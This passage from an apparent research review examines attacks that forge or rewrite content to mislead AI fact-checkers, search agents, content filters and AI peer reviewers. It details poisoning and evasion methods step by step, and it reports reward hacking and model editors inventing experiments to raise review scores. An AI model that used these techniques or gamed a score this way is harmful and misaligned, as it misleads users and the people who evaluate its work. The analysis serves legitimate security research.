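Song and colleagues call their setting "decision-based", which usually means the attacker sees only the verdict. But their attacker also needs the list of fetched documents to tell the two failures apart, and the trace to find the evidence to argue against. They didn't test an attacker who lacks either one, so their results don't show how well the loop would work against a product that hides its trace. They also didn't test an attacker who keeps trying without reading the responses, a gap Caville and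 colleagues acknowledge in their own study.

Revising a live document on the open web also has practical drawbacks. The attacker would have to wait for the search engine to pick up each new version, and repeated changes could attract attention. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems by asking the target six questions about its evidence, doing all the rewriting offline against a surrogate model, and planting one document once.

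The offline checks appeared to help, since success on Natural Questions fell from 82% to 72% without them. The value of questioning the target is less clear. Leaving that step out lowered success by nine points on Natural Questions and five on HotpotQA but raised it by one on MS MARCO, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

### Revising a strategy instead of a document

AdversarialCoT starts over with each question. An attacker could instead learn strategies that also work on new questions. This approach may suit attacks on search agents, the question-answering counterparts of agentic fact-checkers. *KidnapRAG* (2026) reports that repeated searching makes these agents harder to mislead with simple poisoning, but that their visible reasoning steps and search queries also give an attacker more information to use.

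*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CREO, an attack that learns from a full record of each attempt: the agent's visible reasoning, its searches, the documents it read and its answer. A judging model labels each attempt a success or a failure. CREO keeps a pool of up to ten strategies, each a written description of how to mislead an agent.

A language model builds the first pool of strategies by forging documents for 20 practice questions, making three attempts at each, and looking for what separates the successes from the failures. In each of three later rounds, it tries every strategy on three questions, reads the records and writes a modified version of each strategy. CREO scores each new version on a fixed set of 20 questions. A version that closely resembles its parent replaces the parent only if it scores higher. A version of a new kind joins the pool,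 replacing the weakest strategy if the pool is full.

Wang and colleagues then tested the strategies on 100 new questions from each of three datasets, with five target models and a collection of 197 million web documents. For each question, the attacker forged one document and did not revise it. Each time the attacker's pool of strategies changed, the researchers also updated the defense by adding a warning describing the new strategies to the agent's instructions.

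The study counts an attack as successful if the agent relies on the forged document, even if its final answer is right, or if the agent refuses to answer because the forged document contradicts the genuine ones. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and dataset. It includes AuthChain, an earlier attack that writes a single document with a chain of supporting evidence and doesn't learn from feedback. Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

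| Attack | Relied on forgery | Refused to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain, no warning | 51% | 5% | 56% |
| AuthChain, with warning | 24% | 14% | 38% |
| CREO round 1, no warning | 27% | 48% | 75% |
| CREO round 1, with warning | 17% | 44% | 62% |
| CREO round 2, before the warning was updated | 16% | 49% | 64% |
| CREO round 2, after the update | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| CREO round 3, before the update | 16% | 49% | 65% |
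| CREO round 3, after the update | 17% | 48% | 65% |

AuthChain got an unwarned agent to rely on a forgery almost twice as often as CREO did. CREO's higher total comes from refusals. The agent's instructions told it to refuse whenever documents clearly contradicted each other, and not to judge which was more credible. CREO's scoring rewarded refusals, and its strategies came to exploit that instruction. An agent that could weigh its sources might refuse much less often. A refusal is also a weaker result than the one AdversarialCoT requires, which is a particular wrong answer.

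The totals don't show whether the strategies improved, because the warnings changed too. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept the warning fixed while the strategies evolved. They measured accuracy, the share of questions the agent answered correctly without being influenced by the forgery. Across three datasets and two models, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen3-Max, average accuracy fell from 19% in round 1 to 12% in round 3. With no warning, the later strategies were hardly better than the first. Qwen3-Max's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 20% to 18%, and GLM-5.1's from 30% to 28%. The later rounds seem mainly to have helped the attacker get around a known warning.

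Another test compared feedback with blind variation over one round, in four combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy was 28.5% both when the initial strategies were left unchanged and when a language model changed them without seeing the records. When the model did see the records, accuracy fell to 23%. This suggests that the feedback helped, although the advantage over unchanged strategies was only three points in two of the four cases, each based on 100 questions. The test also leaves out part of the feedback's value, because the initial strategies already came from reading records.

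CREO uses most of its tokens at the start. The 15 main runs processed 1.48 billion tokens, or about 99 million each, including the testing and the defender's updates. Once the strategies were in place, forging a document took about 2,700 tokens on average, compared with about 1,800 for AuthChain.

The set-up favoured the attacker in some ways. The forging model had the correct answer, and the search system ranked each forged document as if it began with the target question, as PoisonedRAG's passages do.

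### Do newer models resist better?

In Wang and colleagues' tests, newer models relied on forgeries less often but still lost accuracy. In CREO's first round, with no warning, two models from 2026, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5, relied on the forged document in 18% and 16% of cases, compared with 51% for Qwen-Turbo, an older and cheaper model. But GLM-5.1's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, largely because it refused to answer.

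A warning helped GLM-5.1 far more than the other models. Its accuracy recovered to 63% in the first round and was still 60% after the third. Kimi-K2.5, which is about as recent, ended at 30%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 9%. A model's age therefore doesn't explain how well it uses a warning. The researchers switched off every model's thinking mode and didn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

SIREN provides weak evidence that a newer model takes more rounds to mislead. When Caville and colleagues tried all 23 techniques on Sonnet 5, no trials succeeded at the first attempt, and 26% had succeeded after 20 attempts. On the older Haiku 4.5, 13% succeeded at the first attempt and 61% had succeeded after 20. However, the two models worked from different sets of web pages, and when the researchers tried eight of the more successful techniques on new queries, both models had the same success rate.

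## What can an attacker do when the target gives only a verdict?

In AdversarialCoT, the attacker could read the target's reasoning trace and see which documents the target had fetched. But many spam filters and moderation systems show only a label. An attacker can then ask another model to guess why the target rejected the text, or keep submitting new versions until the verdict changes.

A wrong guess about the target's reason can mislead the attacker. Suppose the target refutes the claim "The lighthouse at Port Ellery is green" because the harbour guide describes the lighthouse as white. Another model, shown only the claim and the word "refuted", might guess that the claim needs a source. The attacker would add one, and the target would refute the claim again. Searching with verdicts alone avoids this mistake but gives the attacker less guidance.

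### Asking a model to guess the reason

*From Insight to Exploit*, published in November 2025, compares the two approaches. Each of its attacks rewrites a text until the target mislabels it, with up to eight rounds of feedback. In Dynamic Deceptor, several models share the work:

1. The target labels the text, for example as spam.
2. A reasoning model reads the text and the label and explains what probably gave the text away, such as the phrase "free offer".
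3. A "red" model turns the explanation into instructions for rewriting this particular text.
4. An attacking model follows the instructions.
5. The target labels the new version, and a similarity checker scores from 1 to 10 how close it is to the original.

The attack succeeds if the label has changed and the similarity score reaches a threshold, which was 7 with GPT-4o as the scorer and 6 with Llama-3-70B. Otherwise, the reasoning model explains the new failure, and the red model uses that explanation and the similarity score to revise its instructions.

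Static Deceptor drops the reasoning and red models, so the attacking model has to work out what to change from only the fixed messages about success and similarity.

The researchers tested both attacks on two sets of spam (100 text messages and 300 other messages), 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 political statements that fact-checkers had rated "Pants on Fire". They attacked only the texts the target had labelled correctly.

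| Texts | GPT-4o: Dynamic | GPT-4o: Static | Llama-3-70B: Dynamic | Llama-3-70B: Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

On GPT-4o, the explanations doubled the success rate on SMS spam but changed it by only zero to five points in the other four comparisons, which may be noise. An appendix lists Dynamic's success as 69% on toxic comments and 59.5% on political statements, about six points lower than in the main results, although the settings appear to be the same.

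On Llama-3-70B, Dynamic led by 26 points on toxic comments and 9 on hateful tweets, while Static led by 10 and 14 points on the two spam sets. The researchers read Static's spam rewrites and found that many were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Llama had still scored these rewrites as similar to the originals, so part of Static's lead came from Llama's lenient similarity check.

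Both attacks did far better than PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without feedback. PromptAttack succeeded in at most about 1% of cases. Feedback from failed attempts explains only part of the difference, because many of Dynamic's successes came in the early rounds, some with the first rewrite, which used only the explanation of the original label.

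Dynamic cost an average of $0.070 per text on GPT-4o, compared with $0.015 for Static, because it calls more models in each round. If those averages hold for SMS spam, each success cost about $0.14 with Dynamic and $0.06 with Static. A spammer with thousands of interchangeable messages might prefer Static, while someone who needs one particular message to get through might pay for Dynamic. Both attacks got the same number of rounds, but Static could have run more than four times for the price of one Dynamic attack. The researchers didn't test whether the extra attempts would have closed the gap in success rate.

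### Whose reasons were they?

These tests used GPT-4o for every role. It labelled a message as spam and then, with different instructions, explained why the message looked like spam. The target returned only a label, but the attacker could question the same model, so the explanation was probably close to the one the target would have given. The results are therefore closer to those of a reason-guided attack than to those of guesswork, and an attacker who doesn't know which model runs a spam filter couldn't count on them.

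In another, harder test of Dynamic, GPT-4o guessed the reasons, rewrote the texts and checked their similarity, while Llama-3-70B was the target.

| Texts | Llama-3-70B in every role | GPT-4o attacking Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Hateful tweets | 98.9% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 53.0% |
| False political statements | 100% | 60.9% |

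The attack succeeded less often on all five sets of texts. The researchers suggest that the two models classify toxicity differently, so GPT-4o rated some comments as mild enough to pass when Llama did not. That would be the same kind of wrong guess as in the lighthouse example.

But the similarity check changed as well, from Llama with a threshold of 6 to GPT-4o with a threshold of 7. A separate test kept Llama in every role and raised the threshold to 7. Success stayed at 100% on political statements and fell only to 80% on toxic comments, so the higher threshold alone doesn't explain the large drops on those texts, though a stricter checker might. On SMS spam, the higher threshold cut Llama's success against itself to 40.6%, which is below what GPT-4o achieved against it, so using a different model to guess the reasons may have done no harm on that task.

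The harder test did not include Static, so the results don't show whether another model's guesses help an attacker more than the verdicts alone. An attacker without access to the target's model would care most about that comparison.

Explanations may also lead an attacker to remove the harmful content it was trying to get past the target. In the published examples on hateful and toxic texts, the red model's instructions to the attacking model were to remove the offensive language that had made those texts violations. The target may well be right to label the cleaned-up version acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that many of these rewrites were less aggressive than the originals, so the success rates above 90% on hateful tweets overstate how much hateful content would get past a filter.

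The same thing happened with a false political statement that blamed a congressman for a federal loan guarantee. The reasoning model's explanation was that a government department had made the decision. The rewrite then dropped the false claim that the congressman was responsible and said he had "supported" the guarantee. This is a different claim, and Cen and colleagues' propositional check would probably reject it.

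### Practising on a stand-in

ADMIT, the poisoning attack by Wu and colleagues, gets feedback from a surrogate model instead of the target. The surrogate, which they call a proxy verifier, is GPT-4o instructed to check claims against evidence.

The proxy needs evidence like the target's to be useful for practice. LOKI, an open-source tool, turns the claim into search queries, collects web snippets and labels each as supporting or contradicting the claim. The attacker keeps up to five snippets that oppose the desired verdict and gives three of them to the proxy, which returns a verdict and a short justification.

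A second instance of GPT-4o, the generator, receives the snippets and the justification, which the attacker's own model wrote. It explains why the attacker's desired verdict hasn't appeared, describes a new strategy and writes a passage of at most 50 words. The proxy then judges the claim again with the passage added to the three snippets. After that, ADMIT gives the generator no more justifications and tells it only whether the proxy returned the desired verdict, for up to 50 attempts per passage.

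One of Wu and colleagues' examples is the claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. The proxy rejected flat denials, stories about historical reforms and arguments that merely sounded legal. It accepted a passage that acknowledged Amsterdam as the constitutional capital but described The Hague as the capital in practice. The generator could find this compromise because its input included the genuine evidence that the passage had to be compatible with.

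The researchers prepared passages for 100 claims from each of four datasets and tested them on 11 models, including GPT-4o itself. With five planted passages per claim, the average success rate was 86% when the target retrieved five passages, all of which could be planted, and 75% when it retrieved ten, at least half of which were genuine. On FEVER, a single planted passage in a collection of 5.4 million reversed 58% of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts.

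Success also depended on the target's answers before the attack. In a test on FEVER claims, ADMIT succeeded 52% of the time when GPT-4o had labeled the claim correctly both with and without retrieved evidence, and 98% of the time when GPT-4o had answered "not enough information" in both cases.

Wu and colleagues tested whether repeated attempts mattered by limiting the generator to one attempt per passage. They also tested a version that let the generator see a full record of its failed attempts, which ADMIT normally clears after every three. The table shows the attack's success against GPT-4o when five of the ten passages were planted.

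| Version | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADMIT | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |
| One attempt per passage | 51% | 44% | 65% | 59% |
| Up to 50 attempts, record never cleared | 55% | 43% | 72% | 58% |

Practice added 8 to 17 points, but only if the generator regularly started over. When it was shown all its previous attempts, 50 attempts did slightly worse than one on two of the datasets. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a generator given a long list of failures tends to make small edits to the last one.

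An attacker can guess at the target's evidence by having a language model write the opposing snippets instead of searching the web for them. This raised success on FEVER from 63% to 74%, but lowered it from 59% to 42% on health claims and by four points on the other two datasets. FEVER's claims come from general knowledge, which a language model can largely reproduce from memory. Its guesses about medical evidence are probably further from what a fact-checker would find.

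When the researchers removed both the proxy and its evidence, success against OpenAI's o1-mini on FEVER dropped by about 32 points, although the search still fetched nearly all the planted passages. In most of the lost cases, the verdict became "not enough information". This test doesn't separate the benefit of reading the opposing evidence from the benefit of practising against a verifier.

Preparing five passages cost between $0.40 and $0.70 per claim. Most of that was spent on passages that never persuaded the proxy, which were 19% to 44% of all passages, depending on the dataset.

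### Asking a critic what looks suspicious

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also refines false evidence without using the target's verdict. Its framework, MisBelief, uses GPT-4.1 in three roles. A planner drafts several pieces of false evidence for a false claim. A reviewer checks for conflicts with widely known facts and judges how credible each piece is. A refiner rewrites the evidence to remove the conflicts while keeping its misleading message. The reviewer and refiner repeat this until the reviewer accepts the evidence or they reach the limit on rounds. The target takes no part, so the only feedback comes from the reviewer.

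The researchers used MisBelief on 4,800 false claims in eight subject areas, at three levels of difficulty. They asked each target how strongly it believed a claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without the false evidence. On the hardest claims, the averages across the seven model configurations they tested were:

| Evidence shown with the claim | Average belief |
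|---|---|
| None | 2.13 |
| The planner's first drafts | 2.12 |
| After one round of review and rewriting | 3.51 |
| After three rounds | 3.76 |

The planner's drafts had no effect on average, and the first round of criticism produced most of the change. In a separate comparison, rounds beyond the third added little. The average belief of GPT-5, the strongest model tested, in the hardest claims doubled from 1.94 to 3.91, even though the older GPT-4.1 had done the reviewing. A critic apparently doesn't need to be the target, or even as capable as the target, to find the weaknesses that would make the target doubt a text.

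Some of the gain could come from having GPT-4.1 revise its work rather than from the reviewer's comments, because the comparison doesn't include rewriting without criticism.

Wan and colleagues report an average increase in belief of 93.0% across all difficulty levels. This percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so a target that moves from 1 to 2 has doubled its score but still disbelieves the claim. The scores on hard claims are more informative because they moved from the disbelieving half of the scale to the believing half. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for advice on 800 questions related to the claims, the false evidence also changed 29% of its suggestions, often replacing cautious advice with riskier advice.

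The targets in this study saw the false evidence with nothing to contradict it, which made the attacker's task easier than ADMIT's. One of the models, Qwen-turbo, had belief scores 23.1% higher when run with step-by-step reasoning than without it. Wan and colleagues suspect that a reasoning model builds on the premises it receives and focuses more on whether they are consistent with each other than on whether they are true.

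### Arguing with an opponent

*Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) argues that a single model correcting its own work tends to stick with its first idea. Its attack instead uses two debaters, one arguing for the claim's correct label and the other for the label the attacker wants. The debate has four phases: basic facts, standard arguments, rebuttals and a closing statement. The attacker then shows the target the second debater's closing statement.

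In each phase, the debaters choose one of three styles from classical rhetoric, which appeal to logic, emotion or authority. They start with equal probabilities for the three styles and update them as the debate goes on:

π_new(k) = π_old(k) · exp(η · δ_k) / Z

Here π(k) is the probability of choosing style k, and δ_k is how much better than average that style should do. The learning rate η sets the size of the change, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If η is 1 and the three values of δ are 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25, the probability of the first style rises from 33% to 51%. The estimate of how well a style should do combines its assumed advantage over the opponent's likely style with a judge model's score for text quality, minus a penalty for the time and tokens used.

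After the debate, a separate check confirms that the closing statement argues for the wanted label, since models sometimes go back to arguing for the truth. The target then reads the claim and the statement and returns a verdict. If the attack fails, the debater rewrites the statement once, knowing the verdict, and if it fails again, a new debate can begin. Any feedback resembling reasons comes from the opponent and the judge, because the target returns only a label.

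Huang and colleagues compared the debate with a single agent on 210 claims, allowing up to ten rounds each. The single agent succeeded on 38 claims (18%) and the debaters on 168 (80%). After the first round, the single agent had succeeded on 16 claims and the debaters on 104, so most of the debaters' advantage came from objections they heard before the target returned any verdict.

How the debaters choose their styles seems to matter less. In 800 debates per version, the full method succeeded 97.9% of the time, and a version that picked styles at random with equal odds succeeded 95.6%. But in another test, removing the strategy learning lowered success to 75%. The paper doesn't explain why the effect was larger in that test.

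The main result is an average success rate of 98.8% on four fact-checking datasets, with the open model Qwen3-32B as debaters, judge and target. As in the main Deceptor tests, the attacker could rehearse on the same model as the target. The target saw only the claim and the attacker's passage, which made the test much easier for the attacker than ADMIT's, where genuine evidence was mixed in. The researchers estimate that the target would have given the attacker's label even without the passage in 23.5% of trials. Excluding those trials, the success rate was 99.0%.

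Only 24 of 1,600 attacks failed, and half of the 1,600 were made with a defence in place. In 11 of the 24 failures, the debating model had declined to argue for an obvious falsehood about health.

In tests on four smaller models without defences, the debate method succeeded 88% to 100% of the time and ADMIT 81% to 85%. The tests also left out genuine evidence, so ADMIT could not benefit from having practised against it.

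### Searching with verdicts alone

In the framework that Bethany and colleagues published in April 2026, one agent rewrites the claim, and another revises the first agent's instructions after each failure. Both run on GPT-4o, and no model explains the target's verdicts. The second agent receives the earlier rewrites, the target's true-or-false verdicts, and the results of the attacker's own checks on meaning and fluency. It looks for patterns in the failures and suggests a different approach. After the fifth attempt, the software also makes the rewriting agent's word choices more random so that it tries a wider range of rewrites.

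A rewrite counts as a success only if it fools the target and passes four checks. Two programs measure its similarity to the original, GPT-4o checks that the main claim hasn't changed, and GPT-4o-mini checks that the text reads naturally.

The researchers tested the framework on 500 political claims against four targets. Verifact, ICL and the commercial service Perplexity are current designs that combine a language model with web search. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that matches keywords. The researchers also ran a version in which the instructions never changed, to find out what the second agent added. All versions could query the target up to ten times per claim.

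| Target | Instructions never change | Revised using the last attempt | Revised using all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 35.9% | 39.6% | 40.3% |
| ICL | 20.1% | 25.0% | 30.4% |
| Perplexity | 14.6% | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.0% | 93.1% | 97.0% |

Most of the success comes from trying again with the same instructions. On the three current systems, the version with fixed instructions achieved between 66% and 89% of the full method's success rate. Revising the instructions added 4 to 10 percentage points. The gain was only about five points on Perplexity, the hardest system to fool, which was half the gain on ICL. This is weaker support than Bethany and colleagues suggest for their conclusion that revision helps most against the hardest targets.

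Here, unlike in ADMIT, giving the second agent all the earlier failures worked better than giving it only the latest one. This is probably because ten attempts make a much shorter record than 50, and because the agent uses the record to write new instructions rather than to edit the last draft.

Almost any rewording was enough to get a verdict counted as wrong on ClaimBuster, so the 97% there has little to do with clever rewriting. ClaimBuster returns "not enough information" when a claim no longer shares enough keywords with its stored evidence, and the researchers counted that as a wrong verdict.

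*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, describes the same two-agent design and ten-query limit, and reports an average success rate of 46.92% on four systems. That is exactly the average of the four rates in the last column above before rounding, so the two papers appear to report the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Without ClaimBuster, the average falls to about 30%.

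Attacking one claim took 45 to 90 seconds and cost $0.30 to $0.50. Between 60% and 75% of the eventual successes came within the first four attempts, and Bethany and colleagues expect that more than ten would add less than two percentage points. An attacker whose query limit allowed only four attempts would therefore still get most of the successes.

The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, and their reading level rose from about eighth grade to college. They also used more hedging words, such as "might", "some" and "reportedly". Long, complicated sentences could make it harder for the search step to find matching evidence, or for the model to compare the claim with what it found. The researchers didn't test these features separately, so they can't tell which ones fooled the target.

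Hedging can also turn a false claim into a true one. "The lighthouse at Port Ellery is green" is false, but "The lighthouse at Port Ellery is reportedly green" is true if anyone has reported it. Bethany and colleagues based the similarity thresholds on people's judgements of 200 pairs of claims in a validation set, but they leave human evaluation of the successful rewrites to future work. GPT-4o's check should have caught the worst cases, but GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites. Some of the rewrites counted in the 20% to 40% success rates on current systems may therefore be claims that the target was right to accept.

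## Does answering an AI reviewer's criticisms improve a paper or only its score?

The attackers in the last section tried to get false claims, spam or offensive text past a model. Scientific papers are a harder case because authors are supposed to revise them after a peer reviewer scores them and lists their weaknesses. If a language model writes the review, an honest author goes through the same loop as an attacker.

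AI reviewing is already common. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated. Authors therefore have a reason to try their drafts on a language model before submitting them.

Suppose a paper claims that a new paint lasts longer on lighthouses, and an AI reviewer objects that the researchers tested it only at Port Ellery. The researchers might raise the paper's score by testing more lighthouses or narrowing the claim to Port Ellery, and either change would improve the paper. But they might also raise the score by calling the existing test "extensive", which would leave the research unchanged, or by inventing results from a second lighthouse, which would make the paper false.

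### A test for gaming

One way to separate improvement from gaming is to ask whether the score rose without the work improving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, express this idea formally. Their attacker looks for a revised paper x′ such that

f(x′) ≫ f(x) and V(x′) ≈ V(x)

Here x is the original paper, f is the AI reviewer's score, and V is the merit that careful human experts would see in it. The attacker wants f to rise a lot while V stays about the same.

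AI reviewers often score the same paper differently on a second reading, so the score has to rise by more after the edits than it would from rereading alone. Someone who didn't guide the edits also has to judge both versions, ideally without knowing which is which. That person should check whether any added material is true, since an invented experiment can impress a human reader too.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, collected human judgements of this kind for essays. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving the goal it represents. The researchers started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 judged each essay, giving comments and scores from 1 to 10. A second copy of the model rewrote the essay in response, and the two repeated this for five rounds. Three people then scored each version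 with the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. People agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they saw little improvement in depth, detail and style after the first rewrite, and sometimes a decline.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the earlier rounds gave the essays scores close to the human ones, so the gap between the judge's scores and people's wasn't simply due to GPT-3.5 being a bad judge of essays. The gap was also statistically significant only when the judge and the writer could see the same number of earlier rounds. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are long outdated, but few studies of AI reviewers have repeated the most useful part of the design, asking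 people to score the revised texts.

### Ten rounds of review and editing

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) ran a reason-guided loop on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language technology. About a third of the papers had been rejected. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper, listing strengths and weaknesses and giving an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The same model then used the review to choose a type of edit from a fixed list and propose changes. Another call to the model checked that the edit was of an allowed type and that the text to be replaced was in the paper. This process was repeated ten times per paper.

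The researchers tried three sets of editing instructions. The first allowed only cosmetic changes. The second, the default, neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. The third told the editor to get the paper accepted by any means and permitted it to fabricate evidence. For comparison, they had the model review the unedited papers ten times.

| Setting | Score rose | Stayed the same | Fell | Rose (rejected papers only) |
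|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% | 26% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% | 42% |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% | 28% |
| Fabrication permitted | 36% | 36% | 28% | 40% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic editing, but they also rose for 27% with no edits. The reviewer, Qwen, was very inconsistent. When it reviewed each paper three times with the same instructions, at least one score differed from the others for 79% of papers. The share of papers whose scores fell was six percentage points lower with cosmetic editing than with no edits. Hatzel and colleagues found the effect of editing statistically significant but small. It was larger for rejected papers, whose authors have the most to gain.

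The default setting had no significant effect at the researchers' strict threshold of p < 0.001. Permission to fabricate also helped less than they expected. It raised about as many scores as cosmetic editing did, but 28% of papers scored lower, the same share as with no edits. Nearly all the edits in this setting added descriptions of new experiments or methods, and the editor seldom altered existing results or invented specific evidence. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the additions contradicted other parts of the papers, or that the model's safety training limited how much it fabricated. Safety training can be only part of the explanation, because the editor described new experiments even though it couldn't run any.

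The fabrication results also seem to cover fewer papers than the other results. The published percentages are impossible with a total of 984 papers, but they match a total of 660 exactly.

Cosmetic editing looks most like gaming because the instructions ruled out changes to the research. But the editor often reorganised papers in this setting, which can make them easier to follow, and no human reviewers compared the versions. The experiment also didn't test an editor without the reviews, so it can't show how much the comments helped. The same model, with the same review instructions, guided the edits and scored the results, so the gains might not carry over to another reviewer.

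### Is "paper laundering" only cosmetic?

Baumann and colleagues used a single rewrite, which they call paper laundering. A model receives the whole paper with an AI reviewer's score and full comments, then rewrites the text to try to earn a perfect score. This costs about $0.25 per paper. They tested 60 ICLR papers with four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Across the 24 combinations, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Inconsistent reviewing affects this average less than it would affect a count of improved papers, because random rises and falls tend to cancel out.

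The two groups disagree about what the rewrites changed. Baumann and colleagues define laundering as cosmetic rewriting that raises the score without improving the science. They found that the rewrites added 78% more hedging words, such as "may", and 45% more emphatic words, such as "robust", than they removed. They also read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found that most changes were stylistic.

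Hatzel and colleagues object that the instructions didn't restrict the model to cosmetic edits and may have encouraged deeper ones. The published instructions support this objection, since they required the model to address every weakness and add any comparisons or methodological details the reviewer had found missing. One version called for "substantive improvements". Hatzel and colleagues based their default setting on these instructions but removed the parts that could lead to deeper changes, and found no significant gain. This doesn't prove that the removed parts caused the original gain, because the models, papers, scoring scale and editing procedure also differed.

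Some additions were more than cosmetic. One of the five papers gained a section reporting made-up accuracy figures from an experiment that never took place. Another gained a theorem with no proof. Baumann and colleagues call most of this material "hallucinated AI slop", though they found one addition reasonable, a section on societal impact in a paper about making undetectable deepfakes.

Both groups are therefore partly right. The edits went beyond style, but they mostly didn't improve the science. An invented experiment, for example, is a substantive change that makes a paper worse. Whether the new material is true and supported matters more than how substantive the edit is. Cen and colleagues similarly check whether rewritten claims preserve the original claim.

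Baumann and colleagues also accept that AI editing can make papers more readable, but they argue that laundering doesn't simply improve them. It involves no new experiments and no human check, and it steers every paper towards what the AI reviewer scores highly. After laundering, the papers' abstracts and introductions were 6.5% more similar to one another. The researchers didn't ask people to score the laundered papers, so human reviewers might have found some of them clearer.

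### Changing only the abstract

The attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues leaves much less room for real improvement, because it rewrites only the abstract, about 3.5% of a typical conference paper, and doesn't change the experiments or results. Attackers can also hide instructions for AI reviewers in a paper and refine them against simulated reviewers. Conferences forbid such instructions, but a reworded abstract looks like ordinary editing.

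The attack is score-based and ignores the reviewer's comments. In each of five rounds, a model usually writes four new abstracts. The AI reviewer scores the paper six times with each one, and the abstract with the highest average replaces the current one if its average is higher.

The researchers tried three styles of rewriting. One kept the exact meaning of the abstract, one produced a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the paper's contribution. They tested each style on 80 rejected conference papers, half of them AI-generated, with GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash as reviewers. To rule out lucky scores, they collected eight reviews of each paper before and after the attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the average score rose by a statistically significant amount.

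With the best of the three styles, the attack succeeded on about 38% of papers. Chance could account for successes on at most about 15% of papers, because each of the three tests had a 5% risk of a false positive. On a ten-point scale, successful attacks raised scores by an average of 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini and 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash. These averages leave out the failures, so they can't be compared with the 0.45 points for laundering.

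The reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation. A new abstract can't make an experiment sounder, so this is stronger evidence of gaming than a rise in the overall score. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that human experts would rate both versions equally. That is plausible when the new abstract keeps the original's meaning, but an expert who noticed an exaggerated abstract might well mark the paper down.

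The attack worked less well on 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, where the abstract is a smaller part of a longer text. It succeeded on four papers with Gemini 3 Flash and on one with GPT 5.4 Mini, the number expected by chance.

Attempts to improve a paper succeeded more than 50% of the time when the AI reviewer had clearly rejected it, but less than 30% of the time when it was borderline. Part of this difference may be regression to the mean, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one whatever the author does. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, saw a similar pattern when they had models rewrite 120 ICLR papers more persuasively without changing the reported results. Papers that first scored 1 to 3 gained an average of 1.42 points, while those that first scored 8 to 10 lost 0.88. The pattern did not appear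 when they sorted the papers by human score. Averaging eight reviews, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did, reduces regression to the mean but doesn't remove it.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether comments help when the research can't change. They rewrote each paper a second time in two ways, with and without an AI review to respond to. The versions that responded to a review scored 0.04 points lower on average. The difference is tiny, and the two versions started from different first rewrites, but the result doesn't suggest that the comments helped. The model that rewrote the papers also wrote the reviews, so its comments may not have addressed what lowered the papers' scores from the five scoring models. Requests for more experiments also don't help much when the writer can't run them.

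### When the author can run new experiments

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, built a revising system that can run experiments. Over five rounds, it changes a paper's code, collects new results and updates the text. They tested it on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected. In the main test, human reviews guided the first round and a new AI review guided each later one. The AI reviewer didn't see earlier drafts or scores.

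That reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best version of each. The average from a second AI reviewer, which had no influence on the revisions, rose from 5.50 to 6.15. Choosing the best of several versions inflates both gains. The second reviewer's gain was a little over half as large, perhaps because some of the improvement matched the first reviewer's particular preferences, or because the two reviewers use the scale differently.

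The same system improved the papers less when, instead of reviews, it received one fixed instruction to review its own work in every round. It could still run experiments. Comments may have been more useful here than in the rewriting experiment because the system could act on them. But only the reviewer that wrote the comments scored this comparison, so the advantage could partly come from learning what that reviewer scores highly.

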